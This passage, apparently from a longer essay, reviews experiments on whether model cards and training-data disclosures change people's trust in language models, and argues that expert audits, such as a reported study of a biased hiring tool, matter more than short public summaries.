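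The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a much larger effect than the banners had. By the same calculation, about 67% of the people who saw the cards trusted language models less than the average person who had seen only the disclaimer. Cards about health lowered trust further. Among people who saw no cards, trust was highest in those who understood language models least, and the cards narrowed this gap.

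The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a language model. Confidence was higher among participants who knew more about AI and lower among those who enjoyed analytical thinking less. Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt about these decisions, not whether they decided well. Participants all judged the same sample answers, so the study cannot show whether the cards would help anyone tell a good model from a bad one.

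Participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance. Real disclosures get less attention. For example, a user would have to look for OpenAI's training-data summary on a general help page before it could have any effect.

### Wanting disclosure

People can want disclosure even when it doesn't change their minds. In *From keywords to semantics* (2025), a study of how people search for datasets, participants wanted to know where a language model looked for data and whether the sources were reliable. They also asked for its version number, the name of whoever was responsible for it, and a clear, concise list of its limitations. Without this information, they would not completely replace keyword search with language models.

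These participants already distrusted language models enough to check the models' answers elsewhere. They described what they would need before relying on a model, which does not predict what they would notice in a document. Most people in Chen and Sundar's experiments missed the skew even though they saw examples of the training data, which is more than most developers offer.

It can be reasonable to want disclosure even if it has no effect on trust. An author may want to know whether a company used her book to train a model, and a citizen may think the government owes people an account of the chatbot it uses.

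### Experts who read for the public

Defenders of disclosure can reply that these experiments test the wrong readers. Few people read a company's accounts, but auditors and financial journalists do, and the public benefits from their work. Similarly, researchers, regulators and business customers could examine a model's documents and warn people or demand changes.

There is good evidence that experts can find biases that ordinary users would miss. Waight and colleagues found state-controlled media in an open corpus, and audits of LAION's datasets found illegal images. According to The Emancipator's *AI screening tools favor white candidates and exclude Black and Asian candidates* (2026), Stanford researchers examined more than 4 million job applications screened by a tool from the company Pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants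 had applied for jobs where the tool appeared to be biased against their group. They calculated that the tool would have recommended 40,000 more Black and Asian candidates without the bias.

The researchers needed millions of records to discover this, and no model card or training-data summary contains those. Their work supports giving experts access to detailed data more than it supports publishing short summaries.

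There is much less evidence that experts' findings change what the public trusts. The essay Guo and colleagues used, which resembled press coverage of AI bias, had no effect on trust on average. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which trust labels and certificates raised people's trust in AI, and one of these studies found that certificates also made people less vigilant. Lower vigilance is fine if the certifier refuses biased models, but if every model receives a certificate, the certificates would only make people less careful.

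Experts can also protect people without changing anyone's trust. If a company learns from an audit that its hiring tool is biased, it can stop using the tool, which benefits job applicants even if they have never heard of the audit. This may be the best argument for disclosure to experts, since many people harmed by a biased model did not choose it and could not avoid it by trusting it less.

Experts can do this only if the documents are specific, and most of the EU summaries from large developers are not. Business customers can ask for more, but they may care more about lawsuits and accuracy than about how the model treats other people. The public also needs a way to check the experts, such as seeing their methods and who paid them.

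### When disclosure should lower trust

Disclosure should lower trust when it reveals a bias that matters for how someone wants to use the model. To test this, an experiment has to compare a biased system with a fair one and check whether disclosure widens the difference in how much people trust them.

A rough comparison of cognitive trust in the 2023 experiment gives one reason to favour disclosure, despite the worry about misplaced trust. Among people who found the training data least credible, trust averaged 4.61 for the unbiased system and 3.53 for the biased one, a gap of 1.08 points. Among those who found it most credible, the averages were 5.75 and 3.66, a gap of 2.09. The gap nearly doubled because seeing the data as credible raised trust in the unbiased system and hardly changed trust in the biased one.

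Less encouragingly, accurate labels raised behavioural trust in the biased system, meaning people's willingness to act on its judgements, by at least 1.39 points. The effect was somewhat larger for the fair system, but the difference could be due to chance. This result should worry a developer more than a change in what users think of the system's competence, because a system's mistakes affect the people who rely on it.

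Distrust can also be misplaced. A warning that made people avoid all chatbots equally would not help them choose between chatbots, and it would hurt developers that had reduced a bias as much as those that had ignored it. Zhou and colleagues found some sign of more selective caution. After seeing the cards, people's preferences between language models and ordinary web search shifted for medical questions and for help with impairments, but they still preferred language models for emotional companionship. It is doubtful that they should trust chatbots for this, since Zhou and colleagues also mention reports linking chatbots to suicides.
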